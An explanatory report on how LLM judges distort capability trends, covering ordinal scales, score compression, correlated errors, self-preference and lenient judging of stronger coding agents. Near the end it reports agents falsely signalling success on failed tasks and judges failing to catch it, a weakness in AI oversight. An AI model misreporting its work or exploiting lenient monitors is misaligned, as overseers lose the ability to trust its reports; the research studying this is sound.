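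Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) tested a ceiling explanation for LLM judges in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*. They asked eight models to mark 20 fixed answers from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt described the answer as a revision and gave it a random prior score below 4. Seven of the eight judges gave clearly lower marks in this condition.

The ceiling was a plausible explanation because the answers were fairly good, and a judge that would otherwise give a 5 can only change its score by lowering it. On one creative-writing answer, GPT-4.1 gave an average of 5.00 without the prior score and about 4.36 with it.

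Kapetanovic and colleagues examined all 160 combinations of judge and task. The fall was about 0.21 marks smaller for each mark further from the ceiling, as the ceiling explanation predicts, but once they adjusted for the judge and the type of task, the estimate was too imprecise to rule out zero. Marks fell in 50 of the 60 combinations whose average without a prior score was between 3.0 and 4.5. The average change across those 60 was −0.227, close to the average of −0.247 across all eight judges. The ceiling therefore cannot fully explain the fall, although it may have added to it near the top.

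### Marks give an order but not distances

A rubric establishes that a 9 is better than an 8, but rarely that the step from 8 to 9 is as large as the step from 3 to 4. Marks that give only an order are ordinal, and anyone who averages them assumes distances that the rubric does not define.

This assumption can determine which period shows faster progress. Suppose an error-free judge sorts answers into poor, adequate and excellent. The share that is adequate or better rises from 40% in 2023 to 70% in 2024 and 80% in 2025, while the share that is excellent rises from 10% to 15% and then 40%. The table shows each year's average mark under three ways of assigning numbers to the categories that keep them in order.

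| Marks for poor, adequate, excellent | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | First gain | Second gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 1.20 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 0, 2, 3 | 0.90 | 1.55 | 2.00 | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| 0, 1, 3 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

The models improve in every row, but the same answers show steady progress, a slowdown or a speed-up depending entirely on how much better an excellent answer is than an adequate one.

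An LLM judge and a person can rank answers similarly but differ on how much better one is than another. In *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026), a judge and a human rater compared code recovered by a standard tool with versions tidied up by a language model. Their rankings were similar, with a correlation of 0.77, but the judge's gap between the two versions was 2.8 times as large as the human's. The study had one human rater and 20 pairs, so it cannot show whether the judge or the human was wrong.

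Distances also depend on how the evaluator presents the scale. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026) found that changing one element of a rating scale's design shifted LLM scores by about 0.10 after normalisation and moved about 20% of texts into a different category. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) proposes testing for this directly by reversing the numbers attached to the rubric's descriptions and converting the marks back to a common scale. The evaluator then checks whether the converted marks differ from the original ones more than repeated judgments on the original scale differ from each other.

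### The case against averaging

Bond and Lang (2014), in *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales*, argue that surveys asking people whether they are "very happy", "pretty happy" or "not too happy" almost never reveal which of two groups is happier on average. Their argument does not depend on measurement error, because they assume that everyone reports honestly and uses the categories in the same way. They say it also applies to any other continuous quality measured in a few ordered categories.

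Each category covers a range of happiness, and researchers usually assume that happiness follows a normal distribution across those ranges. Bond and Lang point out that if only the order of happiness levels is meaningful, researchers can stretch any part of the scale without contradicting the data. If one group's happiness varies more than the other's, some stretch will reverse the ranking of their averages.

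The same arithmetic works for two AI models. If the first model's answers have an average quality of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 1.0, and the second model's have an average of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 1.5, the first model is ahead. Replacing every quality value x with eˣ keeps all the answers in order but stretches the top of the scale. For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the new average is e^(μ + σ²/2). The first model's average becomes about 4.5 and the second's about 6.9, which puts the second model ahead. When the leading group also has the larger spread, Bond and Lang stretch the bottom of the scale instead, using −e^(−cx) with a suitable positive constant c.

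Bond and Lang (2019) examined nine prominent areas of happiness research and rejected the conditions for a ranking that holds however one stretches the scale. An earlier version of their article discusses tying the scale to an outcome with natural units as a remedy, as they had done by linking school test scores to later education and wages. The conclusion may then depend on which outcome the researcher chooses.

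*Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (Katoch, Selby and colleagues, 2026) applies a related criticism to LLM judges. It cites work by the psychologists Liddell and Kruschke showing that treating ordinal marks as evenly spaced numbers distorts estimated effects and can reverse them. The paper instead uses a statistical model that does not assume equal spacing.

### The defence of cautious averaging

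Kaiser and Vendrik (2020), in *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?*, reply that reversing an effect by relabelling the scale's categories is often impossible or requires implausible distances between them. Relabelling can reverse an effect only if the effect has opposite signs in different parts of the scale.

Their example uses American surveys from 1973 to 2006. As national income per person grew, the shares of people who were "very happy" and "not too happy" both fell. With the categories numbered 1, 2 and 3, the slope of average happiness on the logarithm of income was −0.028. Lowering the top category's value to 2.47 made the slope zero, and lowering it to 2, the same as the middle category, made it +0.025. Even then, the positive slope was not statistically significant. Raising the top category's value to 5.43 made the negative slope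 just significant.

Kaiser and Vendrik also cite experiments suggesting that people use rating scales roughly linearly, with larger departures when there are only three options. In German survey data, they found reversals impossible or implausible for almost all the variables they examined. But their evidence on linearity concerns people, and it may not apply to LLM judges, which are sensitive to the design of a scale.

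For a capability trend, their argument supports claims about direction better than claims about pace. If the share of answers at or above every mark rises from one model to the next, no relabelling can turn the improvement into a decline. A claim that progress has slowed holds under every labelling only if each of those shares also rose by less in the later period. Kaiser and Vendrik derive limits on the ratio of two regression coefficients under any labelling, and similar reasoning gives limits on the ratio of two gains. In the example with three categories, the share of adequate or better answers rose by 30 points and then 10, and the share of excellent answers by 5 and then 25. The second gain could therefore be anything from a third of the first to five times as large, depending on the labels.

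The two sides also disagree about differences within a category. Bond and Lang's reversals allow happiness to change among people who give the same answer, which Kaiser and Vendrik consider speculative because the survey cannot show it. Such changes are harder to dismiss near the top of a judge's scale, because if most answers already get a 10, much of any further improvement will leave the score at 10.

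Pass-or-fail scores avoid the relabelling problem because they have only one gap, between fail and pass, and changing its size multiplies every gain by the same number. The trend in these scores still flattens as success rates approach 100%.

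## Do AI judges compress the range between weak and strong answers?

AI judges often compress the range between weak and strong answers, but the amount varies between tasks, and some judges expand it. The compression factor λ is the rise in the judge score for each extra reference mark. It is hard to estimate because errors in the human reference marks can make even a perfect judge seem to have a λ below 1.

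### Why a perfect judge can seem to compress the scale

Sorting answers by their human marks and comparing the judge's marks in each group can make an accurate judge seem to compress the range. The group with the lowest human marks includes an unusually large share of answers that the human marked too low, and the group with the highest includes many that the human marked too high. A judge that gave every answer the mark it deserved would therefore mark the first group higher than the human did and the second group lower. Statisticians call this effect regression to the mean.

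Suppose equal numbers of essays deserve a 4, a 6 and an 8. A human rater marks half the essays at each level one point too high and the other half one point too low. Every essay the human gives a 3 then deserves a 4, and every essay the human gives a 9 deserves an 8. Compared with the human, a perfect judge appears one point too generous to the essays marked 3 and one point too harsh to those marked 9. The line that best predicts the judge's marks from the human's has a slope of 0.73, although the judge's λ is 1.

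A second human rater solves this problem if the two raters' errors are unrelated. The analyst sorts the essays by the first rater's marks but measures the judge's error against the second rater's. The table shows the results of both methods for the perfect judge and for a judge with a λ of 0.7, which scores the three kinds of essay 4.6, 6.0 and 7.4.

| First rater's mark | Perfect judge minus first rater | Perfect judge minus second rater | Judge with λ = 0.7 minus first rater | Judge with λ = 0.7 minus second rater |
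|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | +1.0 | 0 | +1.6 | +0.6 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| 9 | −1.0 | 0 | −1.6 | −0.6 |

The two sets of human marks also give an estimate of λ. Here, regressing the compressing judge's marks on the first rater's marks gives a slope of 0.51, and regressing the second rater's marks on the first rater's gives a slope of 0.73. Dividing 0.51 by 0.73 gives 0.7, the correct λ. The method fails if both raters make the same mistakes, for instance by overrating long essays.

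### Twelve judges and 2,377 essays

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) used this check on essay marking in Portuguese and English. The Portuguese part has 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary school examination, which awards up to 1,000 points. Each essay has a single human score from a public essay-correction website, with no record of who gave it. The English part has 1,400 essays, 350 from each of four sets with different tasks and marking scales. Two trained raters marked every English essay.

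Twelve models from four providers marked each Portuguese essay at least three times. Only eleven marked the English essays, because one had become unavailable. Sunkavalli fixed the main hypotheses before collecting the data, but the analysis of compression was exploratory.

Repeated marking separated random variation from lasting differences between judges. In the Portuguese scores, variation between repeated marks accounted for 7.8% of the variance, differences in the judges' overall severity for 16.7%, and their disagreements about particular essays for 14.3%. The most lenient judge averaged 30 points above the human scores and the harshest 189 below, and updating a judge to a newer version changed its average by as much as 133 points. Yet every judge's correlation with the human scores was between 0.47 and 0.56. Correlation stays the same when a judge shifts all its marks or squeezes them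 together, so it doesn't measure severity or compression.

On the Portuguese essays, the judges averaged 62 points above the human score for the weakest fifth and 216 points below it for the strongest fifth. If the judges had just been uniformly harsh, their average error would have been about −88 points in every fifth. But the human scores used to sort the essays also served as the reference for measuring error, so regression to the mean produced an unknown part of the pattern. Sunkavalli treats the figures as upper limits.

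The two-rater check was possible for the English essays, and its results differed across the four sets. All eleven judges compressed the scale on two sets. From weaker to stronger essays, the median judge's signed error fell by 0.72 points on one set's 5-point range and by 3.28 points on the other's 12-point range. A third set showed no compression. On the fourth, which consists of long narratives, the pattern reversed, and the median judge's signed error rose by 2.04 points on a 25-point range.

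These figures limit the possible values of λ. The weakest and strongest groups cannot differ by more than the full range of marks, so the median judge's λ was at most about 0.86 and 0.73 on the two sets that showed compression. On the narratives, it was at least 1.08.

Sunkavalli also replaced the judge's marks with the first rater's. On the two sets with compression, the slopes then ran in the opposite direction, as chance errors in the sorting would make them do. Regression to the mean therefore can't explain the judges' results on those sets. Where compression occurs, subtracting a judge's average error will not remove it.

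### Harsh marking that gets harsher with quality

A judge can compress the scale without scoring weak answers too high. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) examined 258 essays by learners of English. Two trained raters had marked each essay from 1 to 5 on six traits, including grammar and vocabulary. The judges were three LLMs and Jev, a model that returns a probability for each permitted mark without an explanation. Rao and Callison-Burch gave Jev the question in two forms, so there were five judges in all.

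Rao and Callison-Burch regressed the judges' marks on the rounded average of the two human marks and found slopes from 0.29 to 0.44. When they regressed one human rater's marks on the other's, the slope was 0.50. They point out that this comparison understates the judges' compression, because an average of two ratings is less noisy than a single rating.

A rough correction assumes that the raters' errors are independent and equally large. A perfect judge would then have a slope of about 0.67 on the average of two ratings, and perhaps 0.6 after rounding. Dividing the judges' slopes by 0.6 gives a λ of roughly 0.5 to 0.7. This estimate is less reliable than a direct two-rater check, but it suggests that the compression is real and substantial.

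These judges marked too low almost everywhere, rather than favouring the middle of the scale, and the shortfall was larger for better essays. The human labels were 4 or 5 in 36.3% of cases, but no judge gave those marks more than 4.2% of the time. The rounded human label was 1 in only one of 1,548 cases, while the judges gave a 1 between 30 and 376 times. In one form of the question, Jev's average error went from −1.02 on essays with low overall scores to −1.63 on those with high ones. The average error alone would show that this judge is severe, but not that its error grows with essay quality, which is what biases a trend.

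Compression also varied between traits marked by the same judge. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had a slope of 0.32 for cohesion and 0.54 for writing conventions. If newer AI models improve mainly on traits that the judge compresses heavily, a λ averaged over the whole rubric will be too high for estimating the trend.

One possible cause is missing context. The grammar levels differ mainly in words such as "many", "some" and "minimal", and raters trained on learners' essays know roughly how many errors each word stands for. A judge that has only the descriptions may compare the essays with native writing. But another model, Perplexity's Decider, received the same descriptions and did almost as well as a human rater. In one form of the question, its marks were exactly the same as the human marks 51.0% of the time, while the two raters matched each other 51.4% of the time. Rao and Callison-Burch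 have no explanation for its success.

### Avoiding the highest and lowest marks

Psychologists use "central tendency" to mean a reluctance to use the ends of a scale. Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, found it in four LLMs that scored clock drawings, a common screening test for cognitive impairment. The scale runs from 0 (unrecognisable as a clock) to 5 (accurate). The sample had 597 drawings, and human raters had given each score to about 100 of them.

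OpenAI's GPT-5 gave a 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings that the human had given a 0, and a 4 to 60 of the 100 that the human had given a 5. It gave a 5 to 22 of those 100, and to 26 drawings that the human had given a 4. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 5 to only 3 of the 100 drawings that the human had given a 5. GPT-5 showed the same pattern on a second sample of 386 drawings from Thailand.

These errors have a limited effect on a slope fitted to the whole scale. If a judge moved 60% of the answers at each end one step inwards and marked everything else correctly, its slope across the six levels would still be 0.83. But the slope near the top could be close to zero. GPT-5 would not have given any more top marks to a group of drawings that improved from 4 to 5. A capability trend has the same problem if most recent models produce answers near the top of the scale, even when λ for the full range looks acceptable.

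Each drawing had only one human score, so Zhang and colleagues could not check whether two raters agreed. They compared GPT-5 with an image-recognition model they had trained on human-scored drawings. GPT-5 erred towards the middle on 34.0% of drawings and the trained model on 25.6%, but GPT-5's overall slope was only 0.049 lower. Noise in the human scores affects both slopes. Training on noisy scores can also pull the trained model's scores towards the middle, so the difference between the slopes may understate GPT-5's compression.

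Changing the prompt changed how often GPT-5 used the ends of the scale. With 30 scored examples in the prompt, five for each mark, it gave the correct score to 52% of the best drawings instead of 22%, and to 41% of the worst instead of 35%. When Zhang and colleagues removed the medical language, in case it was making the model cautious, the share of the best drawings that received a 5 fell to 5%.

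### Smaller errors and wider gaps

Vera Pichardo (2026), in *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data*, reports a fourfold "variance compression" when a language model rates its own text, but the term there refers to the spread of rating errors, not the range of marks. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 345 survey answers, each meant to express a particular rating from 1 to 5, and then rated them. The variance of its errors was 0.21, compared with 0.87 for a method that measures how similar a text is to sample statements for each rating.

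So the errors were less scattered, but λ can't be inferred from that alone. The average error was close to zero for texts meant to express the most extreme ratings and largest, at −0.66, for texts meant to express a 2, so the judge preserved the distance between the two ends of the scale. The intended ratings were fixed before the texts were rated, which avoids grouping texts by human ratings that contain errors of their own. But nobody checked whether each text expressed its intended rating.

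A judge can also exaggerate differences. In *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code*, the judge scored two versions of recovered code further apart than the human did, and they disagreed more about the weaker version. For overall usefulness, the raw code averaged 3.00 from the human and 1.30 from the judge, while the tidied version averaged 4.25 from the human and 4.75 from the judge. The judge's gap between the versions was more than twice the human's for structural clarity but only about 10% larger for the usefulness of comments. The comparison is too small to estimate λ, but it suggests that λ may exceed 1.

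### Changing the scale, the prompt or the judge

*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) tested 120 judge designs, which combined ten models, four rating scales and three levels of prompt detail. Each design rated 501 sentences for sentiment and 521 for toxicity. The reference score for each sentence was the average of 10 human ratings for sentiment or 15 for toxicity. Averaging this many ratings removes most of the random error in the human ratings, so regression to the mean is a minor concern here.

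With scores converted to a scale from 1 to 7, a design's average error was typically 0.11 points. But changing the rating scale alone could shift that error by as much as 0.93 points, and changing the model alone could shift it by as much as 0.53. More detailed prompts reduced the typical average error on toxicity from 0.21 to 0.12 points but made little difference to the error on sentiment.

Most of the effect of the scale came from the −3 to 3 scale, on which the judges overrated toxicity by an average of 0.31 points. Vaugrante and Hagendorff suggest that the judges took 0 to mean "neutral" when it was meant as the midpoint between harmless and extremely toxic. A harmless sentence scored 0 becomes a 4 after conversion, although it deserves about a 1. Such errors would be largest at the bottom of the scale, so they would reduce λ as well as raise the average.

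The study does not report λ, but its agreement figures put a lower bound on it. On sentiment, agreement with the human averages was about 0.96 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement. If alpha treats the ratings as ordinary numbers, this requires a λ of at least about 0.75. On toxicity, the shortest prompts produced agreement of 0.91, which implies a λ of at least about 0.64. Severe compression is therefore unlikely on these short, simple items.

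Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had six LLMs and twelve graduate students mark the same 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The LLMs' average marks agreed best with the students' average marks on the 0–5 scale and worst on the 0–10 scale. Their measure of agreement falls when a judge is too severe, compresses the scale or marks erratically, so it does not show which of these changed between scales.

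A separate test on larger samples compared the marks each LLM gave the same item on different scales, after converting them to a common scale. The marks often disagreed when the task was to rate open-ended writing, especially for the weaker judges. Dividing marks out of 100 by ten may therefore give different results from asking for marks out of ten. An evaluator who changes the scale partway through a trend may also change λ.

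### Can a new benchmark borrow a value of λ?

The developers of a new benchmark can reasonably expect λ to be below 1, particularly if the judge has no reference solution and the rubric describes quality vaguely, but they can't safely take its value from another study. If judge scores rise by 0.7 marks a year and there is no drift, the true slope is 1.4 marks a year with a λ of 0.5 and 0.65 with a λ of 1.08. Both values of λ are plausible on the evidence from essays alone.

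These estimates of λ may also not apply to AI capability trends, because most of the answers were student essays, patients' drawings or single sentences, and none of the studies measured λ across AI models released in different years. λ can also vary with the judge's instructions. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, showing the judges the answer key roughly doubled λ. Even a λ measured on the right benchmark with the right judge may therefore not hold if the prompt changes.

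## Do judges make different errors on stronger models?

Judges often make different errors on stronger models, and these errors can either flatten or exaggerate a capability trend. A judge that relies on its own knowledge of the answer tends to overrate models weaker than itself and underrate stronger ones, which flattens the trend. In a study of 35 coding agents, however, the judges accepted failed work more often when it came from stronger agents, and on average they overstated how much new versions improved.

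### When the judge's own answers are the key

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined what happens when a judge model's answers replace the answer key. It used multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards. On Stanford's HELM, 71 models had answered 14,042 questions with four options each. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, 349 models had answered 12,032 questions, most with ten options. A model's judged accuracy was the share of questions on which it chose the same option as the judge.

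A judge of this kind can make two errors. It rejects a right answer if it got the question wrong itself, and it accepts a wrong answer if it made the same mistake. Models tend to pick the same wrong options, which makes the second error more common than it would be if they picked wrong options at random. When two HELM models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices.

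More accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even when they came from different companies. Kim and colleagues' regression on the HELM data implies that two models of average accuracy from different companies give the same wrong answer to about 60% of the questions they both get wrong. The figure is about 74% for two such models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average.

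Kim and colleagues then used the most accurate HELM model from each provider as a judge. The judges overstated the accuracy of models less accurate than themselves, particularly those from the same provider, and understated the accuracy of more accurate models. Judges also overstated the accuracy of weaker models in the Hugging Face data.

To see how this flattens a trend, suppose that a judge answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and that when the judge and a model both get a question wrong, they give the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

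| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 50 | 90 |
| Correct answers on questions the judge also gets right | 47 | 77 |
| Questions that both get wrong | 17 | 7 |
| Same wrong option as the judge | 10.2 | 4.2 |
| Answers the judge accepts | 57.2 | 81.2 |

The judge gives the weaker model about 7 points too many and the stronger model about 9 too few, so a true gain of 40 points becomes a judged gain of 24. If the two models came out four years apart, the estimated trend would be 6 points a year instead of 10.

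The judge in this example is simplified. Most evaluators show the judge an answer and ask for a verdict, and the judge might recognise a correct answer that it could not have produced. The example is closest to an evaluation where the questions have definite answers but the judge has no answer key.

### Models that overtake their judge

The flattening can turn into a reversal. In *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) considered questions with two possible answers and models that are right wherever the judge is right, and sometimes also where it is wrong. They proved that the judge ranks these models in reverse order of accuracy.

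Suppose the judge gets 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions right. A model that gets those 80 and another 10 right disagrees with the judge on those 10, so its judged score is 90. A perfect model disagrees with the judge on 20 questions, so its judged score is 80, which is 10 points lower than the first model's even though its true score is 10 points higher.

Real models are seldom better than their judge on every question, so the judge usually distorts their ranking without fully reversing it. Dorner and colleagues used Llama-3 70B to judge the ten models that led HELM's July 2024 ranking on MMLU, a widely used set of academic questions. Llama-3 70B itself was 79% accurate on MMLU. The order it produced differed greatly from the true one but was not a full reversal.

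High agreement with the reference does not rule out such errors. Dorner and colleagues show that if a judge agrees with the reference on 85% of a model's answers, its estimate of that model's success rate can still be up to 15 points too high or too low. The size and direction of this error can differ between models. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, found a similar problem in an experiment on prompts. An automatic scorer with good overall accuracy had false-acceptance rates from 2.6% to 33.3% depending on the prompt.

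An analyst who keeps the same judge for several years may therefore see an apparent slowdown when the tested models reach about the judge's own level of ability, whatever their real rate of progress. The judge gives early models credit for mistakes they share with it, and marks down later models for correct answers that it fails to recognize.

### Thirty-five coding agents

Li studied work that judges might find easier to assess than to produce. The tasks were 250 issues from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems reported in open-source Python projects. An agent submits a proposed code change, called a patch, and the project's own tests determine whether it resolves the issue. All 35 agents used versions of mini-SWE-agent, a simple agent program, with different language models or settings. Their success rates on the tests ranged from 20.0% to 77.6%.

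Each judge saw the project's name, the issue and the patch, but not the tests, and had to say whether the patch resolved the issue. Three models judged almost all of the 8,750 patches. A fourth, Claude Opus 5.5, became unavailable partway through, so Li left it out of the main analysis.

The judges recognised most correct patches, but they also accepted many that failed the tests.

| | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5 mini | GPT-6 Sol |
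|---|---|---|---|
| Failed patches accepted, median agent | 65.7% | 66.0% | 40.0% |
| Failed patches accepted, lowest to highest agent | 7.5–95.0% | 9.5–90.0% | 2.0–69.0% |
| Correct patches rejected, median agent | 9.6% | 13.1% | 22.2% |
| Correlation of success rate with false acceptance | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| Correlation of success rate with the Youden index | −0.78 | −0.72 | −0.74 |

Some issues may be harder to judge than others, so the last two rows compare agents on the same issues. For each issue, Li compared the judge's verdicts on each agent's failed patches with its verdicts on other agents' failed patches, and did the same for correct patches.

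Averaged across judges, the rank correlation between an agent's success rate and how often judges accepted its failed patches was 0.82. Judges accepted failed patches from the stronger half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than those from the weaker half. They also accepted more of the stronger agents' correct patches, but this difference was smaller. The Youden index, which measures how well a judge separates correct from incorrect work, was therefore lower for stronger agents, with an average correlation of −0.75.

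To test whether the pattern could arise by chance, Li shuffled the verdicts among patches that had the same issue and the same test result. None of 200 shuffles produced correlations as large as the real ones. This rules out the explanation that the judge's errors depend only on the issue and whether the patch passed. It does not show that greater capability caused the extra false acceptances, because the agents also differed in their developers, settings and coding styles.

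The tests could also produce this pattern. A test can reject a good patch because it requires a detail missing from the issue, such as the exact wording of an error message. If stronger agents had more of these wrongly rejected patches, judges that correctly accepted them would seem too lenient on those agents.

Li had GPT-5.5 re-examine a sample of patches alongside the maintainers' own fix. It disagreed with the tests on 41 of 175 failed patches that most of the judges had accepted, so the judges were probably right to accept some of them. But these disagreements were no more common for strong agents than for weak ones (correlation −0.003). This makes bad tests a less likely explanation, although GPT-5.5 may make the same mistakes as the judges, and no human engineers have yet reviewed the sample.

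### Does the pattern hold for other agents?

After seeing these results, Li planned a second test with the same judges and 250 issues, but on eight configurations of OpenHands, a different agent framework. Success rate had an average correlation of 0.94 with false acceptance and −0.94 with the Youden index. Judges accepted failed patches from the four strongest configurations 18 to 28 percentage points more often than those from the four weakest.

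The second test shows that the pattern also occurs outside mini-SWE-agent. It is weaker evidence that the pattern holds for other kinds of work, because it reused the same issues and the same fallible tests.

Data on web agents, which carry out tasks in a browser, show a similar pattern. AgentRewardBench contains their attempts at such tasks, which human experts have labelled as successes or failures. Li analysed 1,106 of these attempts by four agents, along with the verdicts of 15 automatic evaluators. All 15 accepted failures by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the strongest agent, more often than other agents' failures on the same tasks (by 5.0 points on average), and failures by Llama 3.3, the weakest, less often (by 6.7 points on average). With only four agents, however, an ordering like this could easily be a coincidence.

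### How much larger do upgrades look?

For a capability trend, the size of the judged improvement matters more than the correlation. Before collecting any verdicts on the patches, Li chose 20 pairs of successive versions, such as GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. Twelve were upgrades to a new model, and the other eight changed the agent software, the amount of reasoning or the model variant. On average, the newer version's test pass rate across the issues was about 6 percentage points higher.

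The judges reported an average gain of roughly 9 points, overstating the change by an average of 2.8 points (95% interval 1.6 to 4.2). This overstatement is the net effect of two larger errors that partly cancelled. The judges were poor at telling good patches from bad ones, which on its own would have made the average gain look about 4 points too small. They also made different errors on the old and new versions, and this differential error added 6.8 points (interval 5.8 to 7.7).

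If every step in a longer trend had the same average error, the slope would be nearly 50% too steep. That is an extrapolation, because the pairs cover neighbouring versions and some share an agent. The error also varied between pairs, with an average absolute size of 3.8 points and a maximum of 11.6.

The judges' scores sometimes showed an improvement that the tests could not establish. In eight of the 60 comparisons (three judges on each of 20 pairs), the judge's 95% interval was entirely above zero while the interval from the tests included zero. In one pair, the new version combined newer agent software with a higher reasoning setting for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its success rate fell by 0.4 points on the tests but rose by 8.0 points in GPT-5 mini's scores and 9.6 in GPT-6 Sol's. From Claude Opus 4 to Claude Opus 4.5, all three judges' scores rose by 10 to 16 points, while the tests showed an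 uncertain gain of 4.0.

These eight cases do not prove false upgrades, because in six of them the test scores also rose, though by too little to establish a gain with 250 issues. The judges missed three improvements that the tests established, but their scores never showed a clear decline where the tests showed a clear gain.

The judge and the tests led to different decisions in 11 of the 60 comparisons, or 18%. In simulations, a judge of similar accuracy whose errors did not depend on the agent disagreed with the tests more often, about 33% of the time, because it understated real gains and missed many of them. The actual judges' leniency towards newer versions partly offset this understatement, which made them better at detecting real upgrades but also more likely to exaggerate small ones.

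### A habit that the reference ignores

A judge can also favour the weaker model, as Li found with customer-service agents. In τ-bench, an agent talks to a simulated customer and changes bookings or orders in a database. An attempt is labelled successful in the reference data if the database ends up in the right state. Li had four judges assess conversations from two older models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, on 155 tasks that each model had attempted four times.

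On the retail tasks, Claude's success rate was 9.0 points higher than GPT-4o's. Scores from three judges also favored Claude, but overstated the gap at 11.3 to 21.1 points. Scores from another judge, GPT-6 Sol, favored GPT-4o by 17.8 points (95% interval 11.8 to 24.1), so a company relying on them would have chosen the agent that completed fewer tasks.

The reversal seems to come largely from one rule in the agents' instructions, which prohibited writing to the customer and using a tool in the same turn. Claude broke this rule in every conversation. In successful retail conversations, it did so an average of 7.4 times, compared with 0.5 times for GPT-4o. GPT-6 Sol mentioned the rule in 31.7% of its explanations for rejecting Claude's successful conversations, but never when it rejected GPT-4o's.

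Whether this is an error depends on the purpose of the evaluation. The judge's prompt asked whether the agent had followed the policy, so GPT-6 Sol was applying its instructions strictly. Its verdicts were wrong only if they were meant to stand in for a reference that ignores the rule. Similarly, if newer models picked up or dropped a habit that the judge penalises, the judged scores in a trend could fall or rise even if the models completed the same share of tasks as before.

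### Do judges favour their own family?

Many people's first concern about LLM judges is self-preference, a tendency to favour their own output or that of related models. Li's results are mixed. On the web tasks, one Claude judge accepted Claude's failures 5.7 points more often than other agents' failures on the same tasks, and one Qwen judge accepted Qwen's successes 10.8 points more often. But the Llama judge accepted Llama's failures 7.9 points less often. The other 11 same-family comparisons showed no clear difference. In customer service, GPT-6 Sol favoured OpenAI's GPT-4o, while GPT-5 mini, also from OpenAI, favoured Claude.

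*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that judges more broadly favor models that resemble them, whoever developed those models. Goel, Strüber and colleagues measured how similar two models' answers were beyond the agreement expected from their accuracy alone. Nine judges, working without an answer key, then marked free-form answers from 39 models.

Goel and colleagues found that every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself. Some of the higher scores were deserved, since strong judges resemble other strong models. But the relationship remained after controlling for the accuracy of the judged models, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was 10 points more accurate on the multiple-choice version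 of the questions.

A judge's constant preference for one model family biases a trend only if that family's share of the models changes over time. A preference for models similar to the judge could be harder to balance, because Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes have become more alike as models have become more capable. A strong recent judge may therefore resemble, and favor, recent models more than old ones, which would make the trend too steep.

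### Why the bias can go either way

In both the multiple-choice and coding results, the judge's false acceptance rate rises and its discrimination falls as the model improves, even though the two results have opposite effects on a trend. In the multiple-choice example with 100 questions, the judge accepts 10.2 of the weaker model's 50 wrong answers (20%) and 4.2 of the stronger model's 10 (42%). Its Youden index falls from 0.74 to 0.44.

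In the multiple-choice example, the judge accepts 94% of the weaker model's correct answers but 86% of the stronger model's, because the stronger model solves questions that the judge can't. In the coding study, by contrast, judges accepted more of the stronger agents' correct patches.

The effect of a higher false acceptance rate also depends on how often the model fails. Of the 40 points gained in the multiple-choice example, compression removes 10.6, and the judge's increased rejection of correct answers removes another 7.6. The judge also accepts a larger share of wrong answers, but this adds back only 2.2 points because the stronger model gives just 10 wrong answers. Coding agents failed much more often, so a similar increase in false acceptance had a larger effect on their scores.

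A judge's ability relative to the models it marks matters most when it has to work out the answer itself. It matters much less when the judge has a reliable answer key, because it only has to compare the model's answer with the key. Open-ended work such as a patch or a report has no complete key, but a judge may recognise a good solution without being able to write one. The evidence on this is unsettled. *Do Before You Judge*, a 2025 paper on how to choose judges, cites one study that found a strong correlation between models' ability to answer and their ability to judge, and another that found that models good at one are not necessarily good at the other.

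### What makes a strong agent's failures convincing?

Stronger agents may produce failures that look more like successes. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined "false success", in which an agent signals that it has finished a task it failed. The study tested how well judges could tell false successes from real ones on a customer-service benchmark, using AUROC, the chance that a judge rates a randomly chosen real success above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgment gives 1. No combination of judge and prompt scored above 0.65, even when the judge had the full task specification.

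The judges also rated failures lower when the agent admitted them than when it claimed to have succeeded. If newer agents admit fewer of their failures, a fixed judge will accept more of those failures as successes, and the estimated trend will be too steep. The study does not show that newer agents admit fewer failures.

Factors other than confident wording also mislead judges. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* also tested agents that signal completion through a database entry without writing a closing message, and GPT-4o still did little better than guessing, with a best score of 0.54. In the coding study, the judges in the main analysis never saw the agent's final message. When Li added this message to the patch in a separate randomised experiment, the judges' false-acceptance rates changed by −1.5 to +0.6 points, with no clear effect for any judge.

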